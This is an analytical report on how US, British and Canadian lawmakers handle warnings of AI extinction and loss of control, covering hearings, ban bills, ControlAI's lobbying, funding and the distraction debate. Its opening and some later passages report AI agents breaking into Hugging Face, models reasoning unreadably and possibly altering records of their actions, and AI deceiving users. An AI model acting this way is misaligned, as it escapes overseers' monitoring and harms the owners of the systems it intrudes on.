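- The written reasoning that researchers read to follow a model's thinking is becoming less informative.
- Models are getting so good at hacking that they might successfully alter the records of what they did.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had evidence for the second point. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn said, "Minus 12 months". A year earlier, researchers had found an OpenAI model reasoning partly in something other than English that they could not fully understand. This one case doesn't show that all models' reasoning has become unreadable, but Hobbhahn knew of no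 reliable way to monitor a system whose reasoning researchers couldn't read.

Kokotajlo asked Congress to make companies disclose far more and shift computing power away from automating AI research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% instead. A regulator could enforce this without defining superintelligence. But a company that cut the share from 50% to 10% while its total computing power grew fivefold would still use as much for AI research as before. It could also label some of that research as other work.

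His spoken testimony did not mention extinction. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley told the hearing he was unsure AI would go that far. He was much more certain that companies wanted to avoid paying for damage. On the day of the hearing, the heads of leading AI companies were visiting Donald Trump, and several signed voluntary safety commitments. Hawley objected that the companies also wanted an exemption from antitrust law and wanted to write the rules themselves.

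He and the Democrat Chris Murphy planned a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hacked other people's computers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said existing criminal law might not be enough because it usually requires proof that a person intended the crime, and the attack could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending it. Ohm wanted developers to be liable for deaths and serious injuries even if they hadn't been negligent.

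Liability is suited to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where a victim can sue. It can't compensate anyone for extinction, and a company that expects to win the race may accept the risk of a large fine. Liability might still reduce the chance of extinction if it makes companies more careful about the smaller accidents that come first.

The hearing also covered misuse, despite its title. Kurt Gaudette, of the cybersecurity company Dragos, described an attack on a Mexican water utility in which an AI system guided a human attacker towards the controls and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The case provides little evidence about whether people can control an AI with goals of its own.

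Senators again disagreed about China. The Democrat Gary Peters felt caught "between a rock and a hard place", and the Republican Joni Ernst was sure that China would not pause. Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let rogue agents operate freely. This makes Chinese safety rules more plausible, but China could tightly control its agents and still try to build the strongest ones.

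### What would the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act outlaw?

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Alex Sobel introduced his in London. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models.

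A system would count as superintelligent if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The second test is close to Sobel's, since both depend on whether a system could defeat the authorities that are supposed to stop it. The first is far broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. An AI that equals people at many tasks would qualify, even if it were worse at others and always obeyed. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet this test, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any system that did. If the sponsors only want to stop AI that could escape human control, the second test alone would do this much better.

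A person who broke or evaded the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it.

Opponents' main objection is competition with China. Trump and Johnson argue that strict rules would give China the lead, and a ban is the strictest rule available. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Chinese developers need advanced chips, so export controls could slow them without China's consent. But the American ban would take effect without an agreement, so American companies would have to stop first, without knowing whether the controls would work.

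The pause has a different weakness because its length would depend on the new agency. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the agency unstaffed, and one who liked AI could shorten it by appointing someone to write lenient rules quickly. The permanent ban would at least survive the appointment of an official friendly to AI, though someone would still have to enforce it.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said support for the bill was unclear, but noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both already opposed data centres. Klobuchar was working on a narrower bill about AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats. It would require developers to test models with government experts. Members who feared terrorists using AI could support that bill without believing that superintelligence was possible.

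### New York asks for a number

On 5 October the New York City Council heard testimony under oath from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026). Meta had already agreed to come, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena.

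The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk.

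Others had estimated the risk. Coxon told the same hearing that humanity was more likely than not to lose control on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Amodei had said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Witnesses under oath can be punished only for saying what they know to be false, so an oath doesn't make such estimates more reliable.

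Dwyer said companies should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. This was more useful than a number because a legislature could turn it into law, and Russell had been asking for something similar since 2023. The hard part would be deciding who judges the case, since OpenAI had presumably thought its July test was safe.

### What the November elections may change

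Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and will decide which hearings to hold and which witnesses to subpoena. Hawley will lose his chair, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse. Sanders, who called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December, plans to reintroduce his, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

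Regulation was a more likely result than a ban. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reporting and transparency rules. Some members also wanted companies to keep a kill switch. These proposals are much closer to what the British business committee had just recommended than to Sanders's bill. Democrats had not agreed on which proposals to put into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

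Congress had not even settled which committee should handle AI. House Democrats had considered a select committee on AI before the election, and the Center for American Progress proposed one drawn from both houses to deal with automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. A single committee could develop more expertise than several that each handle part of the subject. But earlier working groups on AI had produced proposals and road maps without getting a law passed.

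Trump will still be president, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. It asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate people about AI. None of these goals concerns loss of control, so a bill designed to get Trump's signature could easily leave that risk out.

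### Which legislatures take the warning seriously?

Any answer has to be tentative, because the comparison covers only the United States, Britain and Canada, which differ in many other ways.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers based there | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Google DeepMind | None of these |
| Government testing institute | Budget of about $10 million a year | Budget about eight times as large | Founded in November 2024 |
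| Furthest step towards a ban by December 2026 | A bill from two progressive members | A committee's recommendation and a private member's bill | Support from individual members and one party's MPs |
| Law against superintelligence | None | None | None |

An incident seems to make the most difference to what lawmakers do next. In June 2026 Congress was discussing software flaws and Chinese models, and by the end of September it had a kill switch bill, a formal investigation and a hearing on rogue agents. The break-in gave American lawmakers a problem they could legislate on without deciding whether they believed AI could cause extinction. Coxon's resignation came in the same period, so the break-in doesn't explain everything. Legislatures can also take the warning seriously without an incident. British peers debated a moratorium in January 2026, and Canadian MPs had been hearing about a treaty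 since December 2025.

Party control matters less than the contrast between 2023 and 2025 suggests. The Senate's attention turned to China under a Republican chair, but a Republican also led the "Rogue AI" hearing, and Cruz sounded very different in September 2026 than in May 2025. The president's views are probably a bigger obstacle than the majority in either house, because he can veto a bill that both parties support.

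Because most of the companies building frontier AI are in the United States, American legislators can summon their staff and could stop their work, whereas a Canadian ban would stop very little current work. But the United States also has the most money and military advantage to lose. This may be why a proposed ban has gone further in Britain, which has only one leading developer. Canada has even less to lose and hasn't gone as far, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

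A well-funded testing institute gives lawmakers evidence that is independent of companies and campaigns. British peers have repeatedly quoted AISI's findings, and Andy Burnham read its warning aloud to MPs. At Hawley's hearing, METR and Apollo Research supplied the technical evidence instead. METR had been able to investigate only one of OpenAI's incidents, because OpenAI decided how much access it had.

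## Who brings this testimony to lawmakers, and how much does lobbying explain?

Lobbying explains much of what happened in Westminster and Ottawa in late 2025 and early 2026, when campaigners briefed lawmakers, helped with speeches and supplied witnesses. It explains much less of the 2023 hearings, which took place before the main British campaign began, or of Congress's reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. AI companies also lobby, with far more people than the campaigners have.

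### Four kinds of witness

The witnesses who have warned of extinction or loss of control fall roughly into four groups. Each group knows something useful, though nobody has first-hand knowledge of superintelligence, since it doesn't exist.

| Group | Examples | What they know at first hand | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Michael Cohen, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio | How developers train AI and which methods of control researchers have tried | Research money and reputation |
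| Campaigners | Andrea Miotti, Max Tegmark, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié | How lawmakers respond to the warning | Donations, which depend on people believing in the danger |
| Former employees | Steven Adler, Daniel Kokotajlo | How a company tested its models and treated its staff, up to the day they left | Attention for the organisations they have since founded |
| Company executives | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei | Unreleased models, internal tests and spending | Rules that suit their company, and a name for powerful products |

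David Krueger told Canadian MPs that he went to study under Bengio hoping to learn that experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction from AI (transcript on openparliament.ca). Instead, he found that hardly anyone was thinking about the question and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The incentives have since changed. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for safe AI development by Bengio and his non-profit LawZero (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Bengio had warned senators about rogue AI three years earlier, so this funding can't explain why he started.

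Former employees dominate the insider testimony partly because current ones seldom speak. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi says companies discourage staff from discussing existential risk in public, and argues that they wouldn't if the warnings were marketing. This is a fair but incomplete reply to Dame Wendy Hall's suspicion, because a company might like its chief executive to talk about danger and still want its engineers to keep quiet.

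Executives also accuse one another of self-interest. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, said that a few Silicon Valley companies were trying to "pull up the ladder behind them" when Amodei asked for looser antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. He called percentage estimates of extinction risk a "gut vibe check", CityNews reported. He is right that they are judgments, but he competes with these companies and would have to obey any rules himself.

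The groups overlap more than a witness list shows. Krueger teaches and also runs an organisation called Evitable, and he, Russell and Kokotajlo have all endorsed the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. A senator who hears a professor, a former employee and a campaigner may therefore be hearing from three supporters of the same campaign. However, Russell was warning the Lords and the US Senate well before the statement existed.

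### From a cold email to a draft bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By February 2026 Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff, according to her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for peers and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

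Parliamentarians often have only two to five staff and little time for technical papers, so a clear conversation can influence them a lot. García Martínez found them very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive users without any engineer having programmed them to. One stopped her halfway through their meeting and asked what a single parliamentarian could do about it. She now suggests next steps earlier.

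The first step is usually to sign a public statement. The British one says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It also says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to introduce the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

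The mention of extinction doesn't make the British statement much harder to sign, because signatories agree only that other people have warned of it. They also ask for regulation that Labour had already promised. The statement does not mention a ban. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, is among its supporters.

ControlAI then uses the signatures to get more. Early supporters introduced their colleagues to the group. ControlAI says the British list also helps abroad, because its staff in Canada, Germany and the United States could start by telling lawmakers that dozens of their British counterparts had recognised the risk. This is sensible campaigning, but it makes later signatures weaker evidence than early ones, since some people sign partly because others have.

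Campaign groups also help supporters with what to say. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech", according to Hansard (2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt opened the moratorium debate by thanking it for "the support it is giving me", according to Parallel Parliament. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, says it proposed the Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches.

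Peers and MPs routinely use briefing notes from charities and companies, and both peers disclosed the help. But because of that help, their two speeches may be weaker evidence of independent concern.

The last stage is legislation. ControlAI drafted a full bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office, according to the British version of its *Campaign Statement*. In March 2026 Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI also drafted the bill Sobel introduced in September, and has shared a draft with congressional offices of both American parties, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

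In Canada its staff have also appeared as witnesses. ControlAI lists two Commons committees and two Senate committees.

### How many lawmakers have signed?

All the figures in this table are ControlAI's own count, or come from people who work with it.

| | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| First briefings | September 2024 | July 2025 |
| Briefings | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | Over 135 lawmakers by November 2026 |
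| Public supporters | More than 125 by July 2026 | Over 40 by November 2026 |
| Staff who brief lawmakers | About three | One |
| What the statement asks for | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | An international agreement to prohibit superintelligence |

In Canada, Samuel Buteau, a former safety researcher in Bengio's group, has been briefing lawmakers. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, which he wrote as Ishual (2026), he says he has briefed over 100 MPs and over 20 senators in 16 months, each for at least half an hour. That is roughly three in ten of the country's federal lawmakers, a large share for one person to reach.

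If the Canadian total of 40 counts each of the Bloc Québécois MPs on whose behalf a colleague signed, about half of it comes from a single party's decision. According to ControlAI, the supporters outside the Bloc include three Liberals who have served as ministers, among them Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment of the British campaign. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest. They report that about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. They also compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it is among the fastest.

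That conclusion depends on what you count. Of ControlAI's 125 supporters in May 2026, 32 sat in devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so fewer than 50 were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, got 87 MPs in about a year, though it had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a well-known cause. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion on climate change, which takes less commitment, and also secured a law. lgonza and the co-author also count from December 2024, three months after García Martínez says she began asking for signatures.

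The 48.5% is also hard to interpret because people who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than people who ignore the email, and some of them might have signed anyway. A fairer test would brief a random half of those willing to meet and compare the two halves a few months later.

ControlAI's campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about 15 months after it started, and had 125 five months later. It gained about seven supporters a month until December and five a month afterwards, when its staff were also spending time on speeches and amendments and had presumably already signed up the easiest people. García Martínez writes that support began to spread faster once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, which may be true of 2025 but doesn't show in the later totals.

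Fewer back a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers signed the 11 September 2026 letter asking Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. According to Stan, they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

### Who pays for the warning?

*Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), a November 2023 investigation of the movement's funding by the Canadian business news site The Logic, described a coordinated and well-funded effort to convince lawmakers and the public that AI threatens humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy had been a major donor to both the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. It had also funded Russell's research centre and paid the salaries of technology fellows working in the US Senate. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Facebook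 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In Canada, Tessari L'Allié received two grants in 2022, of US$87,000 and US$17,000, from a fund linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with donations and careers. Open Philanthropy also supported that fund.

The people Brownell reached disputed parts of this account. Anthony Aguirre said that the Future of Life Institute had taken nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. Bengio said he belonged to neither organisation and was trying to protect democracy and humanity. Tessari L'Allié said the grants went to individuals, and that AI Governance and Safety Canada accepted no foreign money. He thought it "entirely valid to question the motives of people", but described the effective altruists he had met as mostly "well-meaning nerds". Hinton and Open Philanthropy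 did not reply.

Richard Sutton, another Canadian pioneer of AI, had read the movement's main books and told Brownell he could not find an argument in them, only people using "all the levers to generate fear". Cohen's paper does contain an argument, though its assumptions are open to dispute. Amir Hajian of Arteria AI worried that strict safety rules would protect big companies by ruining small ones.

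The investigation shows that the best-known warnings of 2023 had connected backers, which is a good reason not to treat each new open letter as an independent discovery. It doesn't show that the donors bought anyone's opinion. Open Philanthropy, one of those donors, had also given US$30 million to OpenAI, which complicates any account of the donors' influence. The investigation does not mention ControlAI, which began briefing British lawmakers ten months later, so it provides no evidence about who funds that campaign.

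Its most useful interview may be with Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico. He signed the letter calling for a pause out of concern about jobs and personal data, but declined the institute's invitation to sign the extinction statement because he felt "something was off". Many lawmakers may likewise sign for their own reasons. Baroness Berger, a leading supporter of ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that success would include serious investment in British AI.

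### The companies' lobbying

Companies have much easier access to decision-makers. In British transparency records for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, including 314 at the technology department. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined. ControlAI had no meetings at that department and about one elsewhere, though it had also briefed the prime minister's office.

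Not all of these 530 meetings were attempts to stop regulation. A minister might meet Google about a data centre, and the technology department is supposed to attract investment. The records also leave out meetings with MPs and special advisers, so nobody can compare the two sides' lobbying of backbenchers.

García Martínez quotes another advocate's count of 299 US federal lobbyists at four companies in 2024: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. Amazon's lobbyists work on many issues besides AI, so the count is harder to interpret than the political spending. She cites a New York Times report that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two groups that would try to unseat politicians they considered not enthusiastic enough about AI development.

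Critics in Canada also complained about access. In *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right*, Black (2025), the head of GoodBot, wrote that many non-industry members of the government's AI task force received substantial funding from big AI companies or Silicon Valley foundations. She thought the government was sidelining researchers on privacy and online harms.

Campaigners mostly talk to backbenchers and peers, while companies talk to ministers. This fits the British record fairly well, since backbenchers and peers have called for bans and ministers have avoided them. But ministers would have reasons to hesitate even without lobbying, because they are responsible for economic growth and relations with Donald Trump.

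### What can lobbying explain?

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) writes that the group's work "led to" both Lords debates of January 2026 and to the Canadian hearings on superintelligence. The claim about the debates is convincing, because both peers who opened them thanked ControlAI and Fairfax's requests closely matched those its adviser Connor Leahy made in Ottawa.

The Canadian claim is plausible but harder to check. The ethics committee agreed in September 2025 to study AI, two months after Buteau's first meeting, but it also covers privacy and might well have studied AI anyway. ControlAI more likely affected the choice of witnesses, because members in Ottawa propose names themselves and persuading a few of them could be enough. Canadian MPs also heard the warning from others. Tessari L'Allié had testified about loss of control in January 2024, and AIGS Canada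 describes itself as the first civil society group in the country to do this kind of work.

News coverage is a poor alternative explanation for the hearings and debates of this period. According to CityNews, warnings about existential risk largely faded from the headlines after Trump returned to office and governments turned to the economic benefits of AI. The warnings returned to the headlines when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Canadian hearings and the Lords debates took place in between, when lawmakers were unlikely to have picked up the subject from the news.

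Progress in AI itself is a better explanation. García Martínez concedes that sexual deepfakes and the visible speed of development made parliamentarians more receptive. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 brought a brief period of attention, though its author thinks policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. Better models can explain why more lawmakers worried about AI, but not why several of them asked for the same treaty in similar words.

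The break-in that OpenAI disclosed explains Congress's interest after July 2026 much better than ControlAI's campaign does. ControlAI had only about one full-time person working on Congress and, by spring, had met 18 members and staff from more than 90 offices. Ted Lieu's kill switch bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Zvi quotes Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. After Coxon resigned, a meeting planned with one representative drew about six, who asked "How much time do we have?"

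Even then, some of them already knew about the risk. Zvi writes that a book on AI extinction had persuaded Greg Casar, the co-sponsor of Bernie Sanders's ban, before either event. In Britain, Berger told Ahmed that she could not believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find the attack, which someone who had never heard of loss of control might not have looked for.

Miotti notes that the letter from more than 70 parliamentarians came three days after Coxon's warning, and he treats this as a sign of momentum. But collecting 70 names in three days would be very fast unless most of the signatories were already supporters. ControlAI had also drafted Sobel's bill before Coxon resigned. The resignation probably affected how much attention the letter received more than it affected who signed it.

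The last possible explanation is public opinion. In polling that Zvi cites, 64% of US voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But even after a sharp rise in September, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. People can hold a strong opinion on an issue without basing their vote on it, and American polls are weak evidence of what British or Canadian voters want.

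Campaigns also produce some of the public opinion that lawmakers see. By Andrea's count, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools by January 2026 to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers, or about five each. An MP can't easily tell how many of those constituents would have written without a ready-made email. The direct effect in Britain seems to have been small, since lgonza and a co-author credit such emails with only five to ten signatures.

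Two members of the human rights committee that recommended a ban, Sobel and Sir Desmond Swayne, were ControlAI supporters. The business committee heard from former employees and AI companies, and its report did not propose a ban.

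## Does talk of extinction draw lawmakers away from present harms?

Committee hearings show little sign that talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from present harms. Members who heard that AI might kill everyone mostly went on to ask about chatbots, fake videos and jobs. Governments, particularly Britain's, have neglected some present harms, but more because they were pursuing economic growth than because they feared extinction. It is harder to tell whether warnings of extinction help AI companies, because the companies' conduct is mixed.

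The complaint, often called the distraction objection, combines three claims:

- Talk of extinction uses up time and attention that lawmakers would otherwise give to harms people already suffer, such as biased hiring systems.
- It changes policy, so that money and laws go to hypothetical dangers instead.
- It serves AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A committee could spend a whole day on extinction and then recommend nothing but rules on facial recognition.

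### Who worried about attention

The editors of *Nature* claimed in 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Several Canadian executives said similar things that spring. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, Snyder (2023) reported that Nicole Janssen, who jointly runs the Edmonton company AltaML, had at first ignored the extinction statement because she thought it "so outlandish". She wanted policymakers to do more about responsible development, but thought the focus on existential risk distracted from finding solutions.

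Aidan Gomez of Cohere feared that real concerns would "get washed out by concerns informed by science fiction". He thought superhuman AI was entirely possible, but said it would need access to virtually all of society's most sensitive systems to wipe people out. He found it almost unthinkable that people would grant this. OpenAI's agents later got into Hugging Face without anyone granting them access, though that involved only one company's servers.

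Mike Murchison, who runs the chatbot company Ada, wanted AI policy to focus "on productivity, not only safety". His complaint is different, because a government that took his advice might also do less about present harms.

Snyder also reported an argument that apocalyptic warnings would slow regulation. The history of Bill C-27 suggests otherwise, since the witnesses who warned of catastrophe were among those most willing to accept the bill.

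In June 2023 Janssen and Murchison joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton at a discussion hosted by the deputy prime minister, Chrystia Freeland. Janssen said afterwards that the participants were "all very closely aligned".

### An experiment on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

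One group of participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

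Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It affected their views of immediate harms less consistently.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier study | Change in the June study of 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
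| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 came close, and it is what one would expect if the distraction objection were right, since bias may seem less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. The fall did not reappear in the larger study, but that study had only American participants, so it could not show whether British ones reacted differently.

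Participants in every group stayed more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, though they rated the impact of the two about equally. Gilardi concluded, according to the University of Zurich, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim is untrue.

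The survey experiments do not establish whether talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from present harms. A participant can rate both extinction and present harms nine out of ten, but a committee has limited time, and an hour spent on one leaves an hour less for the other. Participants also read five short items once, whereas campaigners have briefed some lawmakers repeatedly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

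Legislators may also be harder to distract than the public, because constituents write to them about present problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, politicians who want votes have a good reason to return to those subjects.

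### One hour in Ottawa

The 26 January 2026 meeting of Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics is a good test because the only witness in the first hour, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, had come to warn about smarter-than-human AI. The committee's transcript shows ten turns of questions.

| Member | Minutes allowed | Main subject | Questions about loss of control or extinction |
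|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Barrett (Conservative) | 6 | Evidence for urgent action; suicide and deepfakes | Indirect |
| Abdelhaq Sari (Liberal) | 6 | Dependence on AI and foreign suppliers | None |
| Luc Thériault (Bloc Québécois) | 6 | Defending Canada against more powerful AI | Most of the turn |
| Michael Cooper (Conservative) | 5 | Chatbots and teenagers | None |
| Leslie Church (Liberal) | 5 | Labelling AI content; protecting children | One, about abilities to ban |
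| Luc Thériault | 5 | A global ban | The whole turn |
| Gabriel Hardy (Conservative) | 5 | Jobs and drinking water | None |
| Gurbux Saini (Liberal) | 5 | Innovation; AI in government | One, at the end |
| Gabriel Hardy | 5 | Polarisation and fake videos | None |
| Linda Lapointe (Liberal) | 5 | Flexible laws; international cooperation | Indirect |

Two of the ten turns were mainly about loss of control, and the same member had both. They accounted for 11 of the 53 minutes allowed, or about a fifth. When Hardy said "we've already lost control", he was talking about fake videos.

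In that hour, discussion of present harms took time away from extinction. The witness list gives the objection more support, because three of the four people who testified that day warned about losing control of AI. The fourth, Etienne Brisson, came to talk about people whom chatbots had harmed. He was due to appear in the first hour, but bad roads delayed him, so he shared the second with two of the others. A week later, all three witnesses on one of the committee's panels warned about superintelligence. Campaigners seem to have had more influence over who testified than over what members asked.

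In London the warning even helped to introduce present harms, since Alton used it to explain why the human rights inquiry mattered.

### Does the warning change policy?

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society, objected in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) that the promised AI bill was not about today's models. A Lords committee had complained in 2024 that policy had turned too far towards high-stakes safety.

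The best evidence that talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from present harms comes from 2023, when the British government held a summit on extreme risks while its standard for reporting on public sector algorithms went almost unused.

Extinction talk could have caused this large difference in effort only if ministers would otherwise have been willing to do more about bias, and at the time they did not want a new AI law of any kind. The later promise of a bill for the most powerful models has not produced a law either.

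Witnesses from rights organisations mostly blamed the government for putting growth and the industry's interests first, Computer Weekly reported, rather than blaming talk of extinction. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch said a recent data law had "decimated" people's protections against automated decisions. Birtwistle pointed out that the government's plan for AI opportunities did not mention human rights. Concern about extinction would not explain why the government loosened the rules on automated decisions.

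Committees that heard warnings about extinction still devoted most of their recommendations to other issues. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions in the human rights committee's report. He divides the proposed law into six parts, and the ban on superintelligence is part of one of them.

By contrast, the report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee devotes about 14 pages to the ten gaps in AI safety and about two to digital rights, according to its contents page. It has little on biased benefits decisions, but another committee had published a long report on such harms two months earlier. Parliament has several committees partly so that they can divide up the work.

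American legislators have also pursued both concerns. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who each led Senate hearings on losing control of AI, introduced a bill in 2025 to ban AI companions for children and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California's governor signed dozens of AI bills in September 2026, including protections for children, workers and people living near data centres. Two months later he published recommendations for emergency shutdown powers and possible limits on using AI to design AI.

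In December the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "incredibly worried" about extinction. According to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*, he immediately went on to describe Britain's dependence on foreign companies, caused by its failure to build its own technology, as the "most chronic risk". That dependence is neither a rights problem nor a loss of control.

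### Does it help the companies?

Hoes and Gilardi cite the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who argue that warnings of existential risk suit technology companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk encourages investment in the digital economy while poorer countries in the global South bear the burdens.

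AI companies have warned about their products and asked for rules. A company that wanted only to look powerful would do the same, but would avoid doing anything expensive. In September 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for a safety framework so that "we don't roll the dice on some kind of accident", according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. In November his colleague Dario Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including audits and independent evaluators, IBTimes UK reported.

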